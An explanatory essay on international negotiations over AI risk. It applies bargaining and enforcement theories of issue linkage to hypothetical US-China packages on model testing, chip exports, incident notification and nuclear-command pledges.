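# Bundling versus unbundling issues in international negotiations over AI risk

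## What it means to tie or separate issues in AI talks

Issue linkage, or bundling, means negotiating two or more issues so that agreement on one depends on agreement on another. Unbundling means taking an issue out of a package and negotiating it separately, so that it can succeed or fail on its own. Diplomats have long had to choose between the two in trade, arms control and climate talks. Governments negotiating over AI risk now face the same choice, because the term covers many different problems and states do not have to address them all in one treaty.

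A negotiator can seek a single package deal on AI risk, whose parts the other governments accept or reject together, or several smaller agreements. These might include a hotline for accidents this year, a promise about nuclear launch decisions the next, and common safety tests whenever the experts can agree on them. Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, treated the list of issues as something negotiators choose, and argued that adding or subtracting an issue can create room for a deal, remove it, or benefit one side at the other's expense. *To Link or Not to Link?* (2014), a study of climate negotiations, describes states adding and dropping issues to shift the outcome in their favour. A proposal to "keep safety separate", or to bring trade in, may therefore be a bargaining move as well as a view about good procedure.

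### The issues on the table

Eight issues come up again and again. An agreement on each would require something different of a state:

- Biosecurity: prevent AI systems from helping anyone make a biological weapon, for instance by obliging developers to block such help and makers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers.
- Human control of nuclear weapons: leave the decision to use a nuclear weapon to people, and never hand it to an AI system.
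- Model evaluation: test AI models for dangerous abilities or behaviour, or make companies do so, and perhaps show other governments the results.
- Incident notification: warn other governments when an AI system causes, or nearly causes, serious harm.
- Military autonomy: restrict the operations in which software may choose and attack targets without a human decision.
- Limits on frontier development: forbid or license the training of the most capable models, usually above a set amount of computing power.
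- Chip exports: for the seller, give up some control over who gets advanced AI processors; for the buyer, accept conditions on their use.
- Access for poorer countries: share computing power, models, training or money with states that have little of their own.

The demands differ greatly in size. A government that agrees to notification gives up some secrecy, whereas one that agrees to limit frontier development could lose a lead in a technology it thinks decisive. The boundaries between the items are also unclear. Before talks with China in September 2026, the United States wanted to discuss joint monitoring of AI-directed cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026). Negotiators could treat that as part of notification or as a ninth issue.

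States negotiate these matters in three settings. The United States and China talk directly, and agreed at a Beijing summit in May 2026 to hold a new round of AI safety talks, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). A series of international AI summits, with Britain, South Korea and France among the hosts, has brought together a wider group of governments. United Nations bodies are open to nearly every state, including the many that have no frontier developers and care more about access. Discussions in one setting can also concern another. For example, Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), an interview recorded on the sidelines of a UN conference on AI and security, dealt largely with the prospects for US-China talks and the cyber and biological risks that worry both countries.

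The choice between one agreement and several resembles the choice between one international institution and several, but the answers can differ. States could have a single agency administer five agreements that can each succeed or fail without the others, or divide the parts of one package deal among five agencies. *International AI Institutions* (2023), by Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos, sorts 49 proposals for new AI bodies under seven models, including bodies that build scientific consensus, enforce restrictions, respond to emergencies or distribute benefits. It leaves open whether AI needs a "hybrid" with a dual mandate like that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which both promotes civilian nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert it to weapons.

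### Reservation value, zone of possible agreement, leverage

Suppose two states are negotiating how soon each must report a serious AI incident. State A considers a report useless more than 72 hours after the event and would rather have no agreement than accept a later deadline. State B fears exposing weaknesses it is still repairing and will not accept a deadline shorter than 24 hours.

A party's reservation value is what it gets if there is no deal, and so the least it will accept. A 72-hour deadline is worth the same to A as no agreement, and a 24-hour deadline is worth the same to B as no agreement. The zone of possible agreement is the set of deals that every party prefers to no deal, which here means any deadline between 24 and 72 hours. If B needed at least 96 hours, the zone would be empty and the parties could not agree on this issue alone. A would have to drop the matter, change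 its own mind or offer something else that B wants.

Leverage is the ability to change another party's terms by changing what it gains from a deal or loses without one. State A might improve the deal for B by offering advanced chips in return for faster reports, or make having no deal worse by threatening to cut off chips that B already buys. Either move could lower B's reporting time from 96 hours to 60, though B will feel differently about an offer than about a threat.

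Kenneth Oye, a political scientist, distinguished "exchange" from "extortion". Leebron (2002), in *Linkages*, a study of what belongs inside the world trade system, accepts the distinction but points out that it depends on what one takes as the status quo. For example, an offer to relax American controls on chip sales to China looks like a concession to anyone who takes the controls as given, but a Chinese negotiator who regards them as an injury may see it as a demand for payment to stop.

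### Internal and external linkage

Internal linkage ties AI risk issues to one another, for example biosecurity to model evaluation. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that would combine testing, security and limits on development. Developers who train models above a threshold of computing power set by the treaty would have to submit to audits of their models, information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes could order a pause if it found the risks unacceptable.

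External linkage ties an AI risk issue to an issue that isn't an AI risk, such as chip exports, tariffs or development aid. Chip exports and access for poorer countries, both on the list above, therefore count as external when negotiators attach them to a safety commitment, even though both concern AI. This classification is partly a convention, since some American officials would call chip sales to China a danger in themselves.

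How closely issues are related affects how easily negotiators can link them. *Entangling Alliances* (Musgrave 2010) observes that subjects such as arms control and trade have few connections, either in substance or in the bureaucracies that handle them, while warheads on submarines and warheads on bombers are similar enough for negotiators to swap one for the other. In AI talks, incident notification and model evaluation are probably close enough to link in this way, but a deal that joins notification to tariffs needs someone with authority over both.

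A government can decline to link issues even when it has the leverage to do so. Musgrave's main case is President Nixon, who obtained limits on Japanese textile exports by tying them to the return of Okinawa, then under American occupation. His administration faced a similar threat to the textile industry from Taiwan, Hong Kong and South Korea and had similar leverage over them, but there it refused to connect security with trade.

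### Four meanings of "linkage"

Negotiators and scholars use the word for at least four arrangements, and any of them can exist without the others.

Whether governments discuss two issues together or separately is poor evidence of whether they have tied them. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that American and Chinese officials discussed AI during consultations on economic and trade issues in September 2026, but this does not show that either government made one conditional on the other. In the Uruguay Round, the trade negotiations of 1986 to 1994, governments gave trade in services a formally separate negotiating group, yet Leebron judges that many of them would have stayed out of the services agreement if it had not been linked to the rest.

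When most researchers write about tying issues together, they mean settling them in one final bargain. *Does Issue Linkage Work?* (Poast 2012) defines issue linkage as the simultaneous negotiation of multiple issues for joint settlement. Climate diplomats have a slogan for this, "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed", which Jepsen used as a title. Countries negotiate emissions, adaptation, finance and technology transfer together, and no part is final until all are. In a comparable AI bargain, China might accept model evaluations and the United States might sell it more chips, with neither promise taking effect without the other.

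A linked penalty is a rule or practice that ends cooperation on other issues when a party breaches a signed agreement on one. Suppose China stopped reporting AI incidents and the United States responded by suspending chip licences. That would be a linked penalty even if the two governments had signed the reporting and licensing agreements years apart. Governments can also negotiate two promises as one package and then keep either in force if the other fails. Retaliation across issues is generally lawful between two states. Leebron notes that its status is less clear in multilateral agreements, many of which set their own procedures for disputes and enforcement.

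Technical dependence between issues exists whether or not negotiators recognize it. In many of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review, computing power serves only as a first filter for finding potentially dangerous models, and evaluation results then determine whether a developer may continue. States could sign such a limit without agreeing on evaluations, but they could not operate it. The dependence can also run in only one direction, since states can test models without limiting anyone's development.

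### Tactical and substantive linkage

In *Why Collaborate?*, Ernst Haas (1980) asked why governments come to see separate problems as parts of a larger one, and he distinguished tactical from substantive linkage. In tactical linkage, a government joins issues that have no intellectual connection to get something it could not get by discussing one of them alone. In substantive linkage, the parties join issues because they have come to share an understanding of how those issues affect each other and of the goal they serve.

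An American offer to cut tariffs if China reports AI incidents would be tactical. The cut would give China a reason to report, but tariff levels have no bearing on whether a report arrives in time to contain an accident. A treaty that combined limits on frontier development with model evaluation would be substantive, provided the governments accepted the reasoning about filters and tests described above.

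For Haas, a technical dependence that only one side believes in does not produce a substantive link. Ruggie, Katzenstein and colleagues (2005), reviewing Haas's career in *Transformations in World Politics*, write that he saw international change as a process in which states keep regrouping issues into temporary wholes as their shared knowledge improves, and that he warned that expert consensus is irrelevant until governments acknowledge it. The same link can therefore be substantive to one party and tactical to the other. Chip exports are a likely example. A government that sees chips as the most practical way to control dangerous training runs will think it natural to discuss chips and frontier limits together, while one that sees export controls as a weapon of commercial rivalry will suspect a pretext.

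Knowledge of AI risk still falls short of the standard Haas had in mind. Maas and Villalobos cite the objection that almost two decades of multilateral scientific assessment preceded the UN's climate panel, and that there is much less agreement about some AI risks. If Haas was right about what makes a link substantive, many links between AI issues will look tactical to someone for now.

Haas placed a third type, fragmented linkage, between the two. In it, a coalition combines issues to stay united, although its members are unsure how the issues fit together. He thought the Law of the Sea negotiations had gone wrong in roughly this way, with weaker states insisting on a package of ocean issues "united only by the fact that they are situated on or under the water". The blog post *Issue linkage in the Law of the Sea* (2011) quotes this verdict and flatly rejects it. The worry still applies to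 AI, where launch authority over nuclear missiles, screening of DNA orders and computing power for poorer countries may have little in common beyond the technology.

Musgrave objects that Haas presumed issues must be intrinsically connected to be linked, an assumption that the exchange of textiles for Okinawa disproves. The objection seems unfair, because Haas's category of tactical linkage includes such trades.

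### Three tests

Advocates of bundling and of unbundling often talk past each other because they have different kinds of success in mind. Success can mean that states reach an agreement, that the agreement places substantial obligations on them, or that they comply with it.

The measure for the second question is how much an agreement's requirements differ from what the parties would have done anyway. A treaty's subject is a poor guide to this. Scholefield and colleagues found proposals for international limits on AI training that start at very different points. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would begin regulating at 10²¹ floating-point operations (the individual arithmetic steps used to train a model), while the campaign group PauseAI would begin at 10²⁵, a threshold ten thousand times as high. Two treaties that differed only in that number would cover very different sets of developers,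 and a threshold above any planned training run would not constrain anyone.

Unbundling can produce some agreement without restricting how countries develop or use AI. In September 2026 the United States and China took up communication about AI incidents without first reaching a general settlement on AI. They proposed a notification system for AI incidents that threaten national security, as Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. By the end of the month they had agreed to set up a communication channel and hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, according to the Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026). But neither the channel nor the dialogue limits what the two countries can train, deploy or sell, and Kelly, Mishra and Murphy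 (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, described the leaders' summit that month as ending without a formal AI agreement.

A channel may still be worth having, since a timely warning could prevent a crisis. But it complicates the third test, because governments can easily keep promises that require little of them. Perfect compliance with a modest agreement is weak evidence that the same governments would honour a demanding one.

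## Bargaining theory: when a package makes a deal possible and when it prevents one

A government rarely accepts a demanding obligation unless it gets something in return, and on many AI issues the return would have to come from a different issue. Suppose the United States and China are discussing two measures. Under testing disclosure, each government would show the other the results of safety tests on its country's most advanced models. Under compute access, the United States would let Chinese companies buy more AI chips. Each pair of hypothetical numbers below gives the American gain and then the Chinese gain, both compared with no deal. The units are whatever each government uses to weigh its own interests.

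Suppose testing disclosure is worth +5 to the United States, because American officials would learn a great deal, and −2 to China, which thinks it would reveal more than it learned. Compute access is worth −3 to the United States and +4 to China. China rejects the first measure and the United States rejects the second, so separate talks produce no agreement. Together the two measures are worth +2 to each country, so both governments accept the package, although neither has changed its mind about either measure.

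### Paying with another issue

The economists Robert Tollison and Thomas Willett (*International Organization*, 1979) used the theory of exchange to explain deals of this kind. They observed that most of the well-known linkage proposals of the 1970s seemed to come from governments trying to use their bargaining power from one area in others. They added a second rationale, that linkage can let countries complete more agreements that benefit both. In *Some Aspects of the Public-Choice Approach to International Economic Relations* (1980), Willett wrote that for linkage to work this way, the issues should have "offsetting distributional patterns", meaning that the country that loses on one gains on the other, and direct side payments should not be feasible.

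If money counted one for one with the units in the example, the United States could buy testing disclosure from China for 3, leaving the two countries at (+2, +1). States do occasionally pay each other like this. The United States once agreed to give Brazil $147 million a year in order to keep subsidising American cotton farmers, and trade experts strongly criticised the arrangement. Paying China for safety data would be even harder to defend in Congress, so the United States may only be able to offer chips, market access or some other policy instead.

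In this example, chips are a better way to compensate China than cash, because the United States gives up 3 to provide China with 4. They would be worse than cash if the United States lost more from the sale than China gained. Linkage works best when each government gives up something it values little and the other values a lot, so two governments with identical priorities have much less to trade.

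Sebenius (1992), in *Challenging conventional explanations of international cooperation*, pointed out that parties can gain from differences in forecasts, attitudes to risk and patience, as well as in priorities. If China thinks a serious AI accident very unlikely and the United States does not, China can readily promise investigators generous access after an accident because it doesn't expect to have to provide it, and the United States will value the promise highly. Both can accept the deal even though one of them is wrong about the odds.

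### One issue too many

Now suppose China also wants a training cap, a limit on the computing power that either country may use to train a model. The cap is worth (−4, +1), since the United States has a lead to lose. The two governments are also considering a nuclear-command pledge to keep launch decisions with people, which is worth (+1, +1).

| Proposal | United States | China | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
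| Testing disclosure | +5 | −2 | China refuses |
| Compute access | −3 | +4 | United States refuses |
| Disclosure and compute access | +2 | +2 | Both accept |
| Disclosure, compute access and training cap | −2 | +3 | United States refuses |
| All of these and the nuclear-command pledge | −1 | +4 | United States refuses |
| Nuclear-command pledge alone | +1 | +1 | Both accept |

The training cap prevents a deal that both governments wanted. If the pledge is tied to the failing package, the two countries also lose the pledge, which they could have signed on its own. Negotiators who insist on linking every issue can therefore end up with less than those who never tried to link issues.

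These are two of the effects Sebenius had in mind when he described adding and subtracting issues as negotiating moves. Dropping the cap restores the zone of possible agreement. China would rather keep the cap but cannot credibly insist on it, because China gains +2 from a package without it and nothing if there is no deal.

Adding an issue can also change each side's share of the benefits without preventing a deal. A milder cap worth (−1.5, +0.5) would change the value of the original package to (+0.5, +2.5). The United States would still sign, but it would lose most of its gain. A government may therefore resist adding an issue to the agenda even when it expects the talks to succeed.

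### Linkage by threat

All the deals discussed so far leave both countries better off than they were before. A government can also use its leverage to make the other side worse off if there is no deal. In *The Politics of Linkage*, Stein (1980) analyzed linkage with simple games in which two states each choose between two actions. He used them to distinguish linkage that one state brings about by threat from mutual linkage, which offers a way out of an outcome that both states dislike.

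Suppose the United States offers no new chips and instead threatens to cut off chips that China already buys unless China accepts testing disclosure. The cutoff would reduce China's payoff by 3 and the United States' by 1. China must now choose between −2 and −3, so it signs the deal it rejected before, with payoffs of (+5, −2). Disclosure is no more attractive to China than it was, but the threat has lowered China's reservation value.

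China might not believe the threat, since carrying it out would hurt American chipmakers too. Stein noted that credibility also depends on whether a state can reverse what it threatens to do. Unlike a kidnapper who kills a hostage, a government that bans exports can reverse its decision a week later. This makes a ban easier to try, but also easier for the target to wait out. A country that has given in to a threat over chips also has a strong reason to find another supplier, and if it does, the same threat will be less effective next time.

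Governments cannot rule out such threats by keeping issues in separate talks. In 1956, President Eisenhower linked the Suez crisis to monetary policy by using American support for the pound to press Britain to withdraw from Egypt. Oye, the political scientist who distinguished exchange from extortion, counted this among the many linkages that neither analysts nor practitioners had anticipated (cited in Sebenius 1992).

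### A formal model, and a case for refusing to link

In the example, the terms of each measure were fixed. Real negotiators also bargain over the terms, and the structure of the talks affects who gets better ones. Ignatius Horstmann, James Markusen and Jack Robles modeled this effect in *Multi-Issue Bargaining and Linked Agendas* (2001).

Two countries have two surpluses to divide, one of size s and the other of size 1. Country 1 cares more about the first: a unit of it is worth b₁ to country 1, where b₁ is greater than 1, and a unit of the second is worth 1. Country 2 cares more about the second, which it values at b₂ a unit, also greater than 1. Each country bears the cost of creating the surplus that it likes less, so country 2 pays c₁ to create the first and country 1 pays c₂ to create the second. If country 1 gets a share x of the first surplus and country 2 gets a share y of the second,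 their gains over no deal are:

U₁ = b₁sx + (1 − y) − c₂

U₂ = s(1 − x) − c₁ + b₂y

The countries take turns making offers, both know all the values, and both lose from delay. In linked talks, every offer covers both surpluses, and the other country must accept or reject it as a whole. In unlinked talks, the countries run two negotiations at once, and no offer in one may depend on what happens in the other. If the countries are very patient, each negotiation ends at the Nash bargaining solution, the division that makes the product of their two gains as large as possible.

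If s = 1, b₁ = b₂ = 3 and there are no costs, countries in unlinked talks split each surplus equally, and each gains half of 3 plus half of 1, which is 2. In linked talks, each takes the whole surplus it prefers and gains 3. Horstmann, Markusen and Robles compare this to the textbook case for trade, with countries exchanging concessions instead of goods. They prove that if each surplus is larger than its cost (s > c₁ and 1 > c₂), linking leaves neither country worse off, and makes both strictly better off when both costs are positive.

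Linking issues can help even when a country would lose from a deal on one of them alone. The economists simulated a large country that suffers from a small neighbour's pollution, where each charges a 50% tariff on the other's goods. Cleaning up the pollution raises the large country's welfare by 10% and lowers the small one's by 7.5%. Abolishing the tariffs lowers the large country's welfare by 0.77% and raises the small one's by 21.27%. In separate talks, the small country would veto the cleanup and the large country would veto abolishing the tariffs. Adopting both measures raises the large country's welfare by 9.23% and the small one's by 13.77%. A deal linking testing disclosure to compute access has the same structure.

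An important exception arises, for example, when b₁ = b₂ = 2, s = 0.8, c₁ = 0.1 and c₂ = 1.5. Country 1 would then lose more by creating the second surplus than it could recover even by keeping all of it, so in unlinked talks it never agrees to do so. The countries divide only the first surplus, with country 1 gaining 0.70 and country 2 gaining 0.35. In linked talks they settle both issues, but country 1's gain falls to about 0.53 while country 2's rises to 1.05, so country 1 should refuse to link.

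It loses because linking the issues makes it harder to say no. In separate talks it can leave the second issue unsettled forever without losing anything, but once the issues are joined, holding out on the second also holds up the first. Refusing to link the issues makes sense only if the first can be settled alone. If China would agree to some form of testing disclosure without getting chips in return, American negotiators would have good reason to keep chips out of those talks. If China would never do so, as in the hypothetical example, the United States gains nothing by keeping the talks separate.

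The model's strongest assumption is that the issues are independent, so that settling one changes neither the size nor the value of the other. The paper acknowledges that this limits where the model applies, and the assumption is doubtful for AI. More chips would let Chinese companies train more capable models, which would probably make compute access a bigger loss for the United States and testing disclosure more valuable to it. Adding up the table's columns would then give the wrong answer, though it is hard to say in which direction.

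### The order in which governments settle issues

Unlinked issues can also be negotiated one after the other. In the earlier case with s = 1, b₁ = b₂ = 3 and no costs, if the countries settle the surplus country 1 prefers and put that agreement into effect before they discuss the second, country 1 gains 3.5 and country 2 gains 1.5. Country 1 takes the whole of the first surplus because country 2 is in a hurry to reach the issue it cares about. Country 1 then has no further issue to reach, so it can hold out for half of the second surplus. Country 2 does worse than in linked talks, where it gains 3, and worse than in simultaneous separate talks, where it gains 2.

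So a country has reason to propose settling its own priority first and leaving everything else for later. Horstmann, Markusen and Robles suggest this may explain why developing countries preferred to postpone environmental agreements until after free trade agreements. When a government presents such a sequence as common sense, the other side should consider what it will have left to bargain with after the first agreement.

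The advantage disappears if the first agreement takes effect only once the second is complete. The economist Chaim Fershtman showed in 1990 that this procedure gives much the same result as full linkage unless the issues differ greatly in size.

The order matters for easy issues too. If compute access in the original example lowered the United States' payoff by 5.5 instead of 3, the package of disclosure and compute access would be worth (−0.5, +2), and the United States would refuse it. Adding the nuclear-command pledge would raise the total to (+0.5, +3), which both governments prefer to no deal. But if they had already signed the pledge, it would no longer be available to close the gap. Settling easy issues first protects them from the failure of harder ones, but it leaves fewer gains to offset losses on the harder ones.

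Yet the two governments would disagree about what to do. The United States gains 1 from the pledge alone and only 0.5 from the larger package, so it wants to sign the pledge now and leave the rest. China gains 1 from the pledge alone and 3 from the package. Including the pledge makes the package possible only if China can again use linkage by threat, on a small scale. It must persuade the United States that it will not sign the pledge separately, even though it would gain from doing so.

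Waiting is risky for China too. If it holds back the pledge and the larger talks succeed with probability p, its expected gain is 3p, compared with a certain 1 if it signs today. It should wait only if it thinks the larger talks have a better than one in three chance of succeeding. This calculation leaves out the danger of going without the pledge in the meantime, which may be the largest drawback of waiting when the pledge concerns nuclear weapons.

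In the original version, where the United States loses only 3 from compute access, the order doesn't matter. Both countries would accept the pair without the pledge, so they end up at (+3, +3) whether they sign the pledge first or later. Willett generally advised taking up international issues in order of their likely ratio of benefits to costs, except where issues depend on one another or where linking them would produce more agreements. On this view, the easy-first rule is sound for most issues. It fails when a hard package falls slightly short of what one government needs and only the easy issue could make up the difference.

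### What each side does not know

In all these cases both governments know all the numbers. In practice each knows its own reservation value and has to guess the other's, and each has a reason to exaggerate how much it would lose by making a concession.

Suppose the United States is unsure whether China would lose 2 or 4.5 from testing disclosure. If the loss is 2, the package with compute access works as before. If it is 4.5, China is left at −0.5 and will refuse unless the United States adds a concession, say one that is worth 1 to China and loses the United States 1. But China would have an incentive to claim a loss of 4.5 even if its true loss were 2. The United States can add the concession and be sure of a net gain of 1, or stand firm and gain 2 with probability q, its estimate of the chance that China's loss is 2. It stands firm if q is above one half. If China's loss is in fact 4.5,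 the talks then collapse, even though both sides behaved sensibly and a deal worth 1 to the United States and 0.5 to China was available. Sebenius's 1992 article cites several proofs that bargaining under private information can end this way.

Proposing a linkage can reveal how much a side wants a deal. James Morrow (1992), in *Signaling Difficulties with Linkage in Crisis Bargaining*, argued that rivals in a crisis may avoid linkages that would help them both, because the side that proposes one risks looking weak. If the United States offers chips in exchange for disclosure of testing, China may conclude that the United States badly wants the disclosure and would concede more to get it. China would then demand more, and the United States, foreseeing this, would not make the offer.

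Trager, in *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve*, reached a related result about compromise in general. When a state offers a compromise, its adversary thinks the state would concede still more, so states make such offers only when they think the adversary is unlikely to give in.

Negotiating over several issues can also make communication easier. In another model, Trager's *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, two states that are uncertain about each other can convey how determined they are through words alone if they are disputing more than one issue. The intuition is that a government that names testing disclosure as its priority weakens its claim to care most about something else, so it has less reason to lie. With only one issue, every government would claim to care enormously, so the others would learn nothing from the claim.

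Morrow's worry is probably strongest in a confrontation, where each side looks for signs that the other will back down. It should be weaker in scheduled talks where both governments expect to trade concessions. It should be weaker still if a third country or a group of experts proposes the package, since their proposal reveals little about how eager either government is for a deal.

### Complexity

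Sebenius warned that several practical matters can make the effects of adding issues differ from what the theory predicts: unintended complexity, unforeseen relationships among the issues, the organisation of the governments involved, the cost of the negotiations, and the information they require. The eight AI issues that diplomats raise most often can form 247 different packages of two or more, and 28 pairs of issues that might affect each other. A delegation will examine only a few of these and may miss an interaction that matters, such as a notification rule that requires a company to reveal test results that another clause protects.

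Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, credit Tollison, Willett and Sebenius with pioneering the study of linkage as an aid to cooperation, and add that they also stressed the increase in transaction costs that comes with it. The political scientist Oran Young went further and listed linkage among the causes of inefficient bargains. If each additional issue takes another year of work by specialists who could have been negotiating something else, a link that adds 0.5 to each side's gain may not be worth making.

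Packages are harder to design when more countries take part. A package between two countries needs to offer each of them something, but among thirty, some will care about only one part and see the rest as a burden. Conconi and Perroni (2000), in *Issue Linkage and Issue Tie-in in Multilateral Negotiations*, modelled countries that can sign separate agreements with different partners. In their model, a rule requiring every agreement to cover several issues can help or hinder a joint agreement, depending on the case. Willett preferred smaller negotiations among the countries most affected to large ones that include many countries with only a marginal interest. That approach suits frontier development, where few states have the relevant companies, better than access to computing power, where most states have a stake.

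### Winning or losing ratification at home

Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, described diplomacy as a two-level game, in which a leader bargains both with foreign governments and with the legislators, agencies and interest groups at home whose support a deal requires. A country's win-set, in his terms, is the set of agreements that would win enough domestic support. Two governments can conclude only agreements that lie in both win-sets. Because both countries must ratify the same text, any amendment reopens the international talks, so domestic groups can only accept or reject it. Ratification in this sense includes informal consent, so it matters in China as well as in the United States, even if the people who can block a deal in China are in ministries and the military rather than a senate.

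A package can create a domestic majority for a policy that lacked one. Putnam's main case is the Bonn summit of 1978. West Germany agreed to a fiscal stimulus of 1% of national output, Japan promised new efforts to reach 7% growth, and President Carter pledged to end controls on American oil prices by the end of 1980. The governments carried out almost all of the package. Putnam found that in each country a powerful minority of officials already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding, but had been losing the argument at home. Chancellor Schmidt publicly posed as reluctant but "let himself be pushed" into a stimulus that he privately favoured.

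Putnam called the mechanism synergistic linkage. Suppose most legislators oppose a policy, but some of them would switch sides in return for more export jobs. Those jobs depend on faster growth abroad, which legislators can't produce by bargaining among themselves but an international agreement can. The package changes nobody's preferences but adds an option that domestic politics could not supply. Something similar could happen with AI. American chipmakers may care little about testing disclosure, but they would have a strong interest in a treaty that combined it with sales to China, and they could bring votes that advocates of AI safety lack.

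The same chips could also cause the treaty to fail. The US Senate must approve treaties by a two-thirds majority, so 34 of its 100 members can block one. If 34 senators consider chip sales to China dangerous whatever else is in the package, the package fails even though the country as a whole would gain 2, while the nuclear-command pledge on its own might pass easily. Putnam argued that the outcome depends on how the gains and losses fall on groups that can swing the decision. A concession worth a lot to a country may win no votes if it benefits people who already supported the deal.

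Packages are especially vulnerable if each part of a government writes its own section. Putnam observed that the group that cares most about an issue usually takes the most extreme position on it, as American departments did over the law of the sea. If the defence ministry drafts the clause on military autonomy and the trade ministry drafts the one on chips, the package will almost certainly be unacceptable to other countries.

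Opposition at home sometimes helps a negotiator. American officials warned Panama several times that a new canal treaty had to satisfy 67 senators, to signal that they could concede no more. But a negotiator who looks too constrained may seem unable to deliver on any promise. Putnam used the term involuntary defection for cases where a government that meant to keep its promise breaks it because it cannot get it ratified. If China had to disclose its test results first, a loss it valued at 2, and then wait for Congress to allow chip sales it valued at 4, it would agree only if it thought the chance of approval was at least one half. Below that, it would ask for more in advance or reject the deal. The governments can reduce this risk by having both promises take effect on the same day. Adding promises that also need approval would increase it.

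Musgrave extended Putnam's argument by giving the president control over the agenda. In his model, Congress blocks any change on one issue and a foreign government blocks any change on another. The president offers both a single package, in which each gives way on the issue it was blocking and gains on the other. The president can end up with exactly the policy he wanted on both issues, but only if all three know what the others want and the president can stop Congress from splitting the package. *Linkage Politics* (Lohmann 1997) derived conditions under which governments do better by delinking domestic issues from international ones.

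### Deciding what belongs in the package

Negotiators can apply much of this theory by picking one issue in a proposed package and asking whether the rest would pass without it and whether it would pass alone.

If an issue could pass alone and the rest of the package could pass without it, the governments should usually separate it. In the original example, this applies to the nuclear-command pledge, which gains nothing from being in the package and is exposed to delay and to objections about other issues. If neither could pass without the other, as with compute access, the issue is being exchanged for something else in the package and has to stay. An issue that could pass alone but without which the rest would fail is a sweetener. The governments have to weigh what they would lose by waiting against the chance that the larger deal succeeds, and they may well disagree. An issue that blocks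 an otherwise acceptable package, as the training cap does, should come out even if that means getting nothing on it for now.

The answers are least reliable when the governments know little about each other's reservation values, when the issues affect one another, or when a small group at home can veto the result. All three conditions make large packages riskier. Bundling is most promising when it covers two or three issues on which the countries have clearly different priorities, neither country can get what it wants from separate deals, and the leaders can win domestic approval for the whole bargain. Each side must also believe that the other will keep its part once it has received what it was promised. The calculations above assume this belief, which depends partly on the penalties for breach.

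## Enforcement theory: whether linked commitments are kept better

No authority above the United States and China can make them keep an agreement. *Trade Policy, Cross-border Externalities and Lobbies* (Limão, 2002) starts from this lack of outside enforcement. An agreement between states has to enforce itself, so each party must expect to lose more from the other's retaliation than it would gain by cheating. Retaliation usually means ending cooperation, so the most a government can lose is the future benefit of the agreement. Linking agreements increases the possible loss, because a government that cheats on one can also lose the benefits of the others.

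### The condition for keeping a promise

Suppose two governments cooperate on an issue, and either can cheat for one year before the other finds out. Cheating brings a one-time gain, g. The other government then stops cooperating for good, and the cheater loses c, the yearly value of continued cooperation, in every later year. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a government puts on next year's benefits compared with this year's. The cheater's total loss is c(δ + δ² + δ³ + …), which adds up to c × δ/(1−δ). Cooperation holds if:

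g ≤ c × δ/(1−δ)

If δ = 0.8, the multiplier δ/(1−δ) is 4. Issue A below might be a limit on training, where one secret run could be worth a lot, and issue B might be incident notification.

| | Gain from cheating (g) | Yearly value of cooperation (c) | Future loss (4c) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue A alone | 10 | 2 | 8 | Fails |
| Issue B alone | 6 | 3 | 12 | Holds |
| A and B with a linked penalty | 16 | 5 | 20 | Both hold |

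The gains in the last row are summed because a government that will lose both agreements if it breaks either one may as well break both. Issue A falls 2 short of what is required, and issue B has 6 to spare.

In Limão's model, δ reflects both the government's patience and the chance that the relationship will continue. A government that expects one country to pull decisively ahead in AI within a few years would therefore have a low δ. At δ = 0.7, the multiplier is only 2.33. Issue B still holds alone, because a government that broke the commitment would gain 6 and lose 7. The linked pair fails, because breaking both commitments would gain it 16 and lose it only 11.67. Limão proves that linking never reduces the cooperation two governments can sustain, but here that would require them to realise that A is unenforceable and drop it. If they kept A in the package, they would lose B too.

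### Where the extra enforcement comes from

The theory began with Bernheim and Whinston's *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior* (1990), which studied firms that compete in several markets and would all like to keep prices high. A firm that undercuts its rivals in one market may face a price war in every market, which acts as a linked penalty. They found that linking adds nothing when the firms and the markets are identical. Two copies of issue A would offer a gain of 20 against a loss of 16, so both would still fail. Two copies of issue B would hold, but they would have held separately. By this logic, a treaty that joins several equally tempting promises about frontier AI is no more reliable than the promises were on their own.

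Spagnolo (2001), in *Issue Linkage, Credible Delegation, and Policy Cooperation*, applied the idea to two countries with any number of issues between them. He concluded that one grand agreement is generally best, because it lets governments use spare enforcement power from some issues to support others. He assumed complete information and no bureaucratic costs, a big stretch for AI talks.

Limão was less optimistic. He shows that when two issues are independent and one is easier to enforce, linking them strengthens cooperation on the harder issue at the expense of the easier one. In the table, issue B had enforcement power to spare because the commitment was all or nothing. If governments can vary how much they promise, they will probably have tightened B already, for example by shortening the reporting deadline until any shorter one would tempt somebody to cheat. Linking can then support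 A only by relaxing B. Limão was writing about the fear that adding environmental standards to trade agreements would raise tariffs. The equivalent fear for AI is that governments would have to accept a laxer notification rule to support a limit on training.

Linking increases total enforcement only when the issues interact. If cheating on both A and B brought 14 instead of 16, because the gains overlapped, the linked penalty would deter it by a wider margin. Limão finds this effect with tariffs and pollution taxes, provided the pollution crosses borders, governments care a lot about it, and industries competing with imports have little political power.

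Many AI issues probably interact in the opposite way. A secret training run is worth more to a state that also hides its test results, so cheating on both might bring 22, which is more than the 20 at stake. Spagnolo points out that governments have to deter joint cheating whether or not they link the issues, so linking does not usually make matters worse. Linking can make matters worse if it prevents governments from giving the two issues to independent agencies that would not coordinate a breach. An AI testing institute might be one such agency, but only if its government could not order it to conceal a result.

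### Whether anyone would carry out the penalty

Ending cooperation on B to punish a breach of A also hurts the punishing government. In the example, it gives up 3 a year, worth 12 in total. Once A has collapsed, both governments would be better off keeping B, so the link does little to deter a government that expects B to continue. Limão assumes that governments would carry out the threat but acknowledges that they might not.

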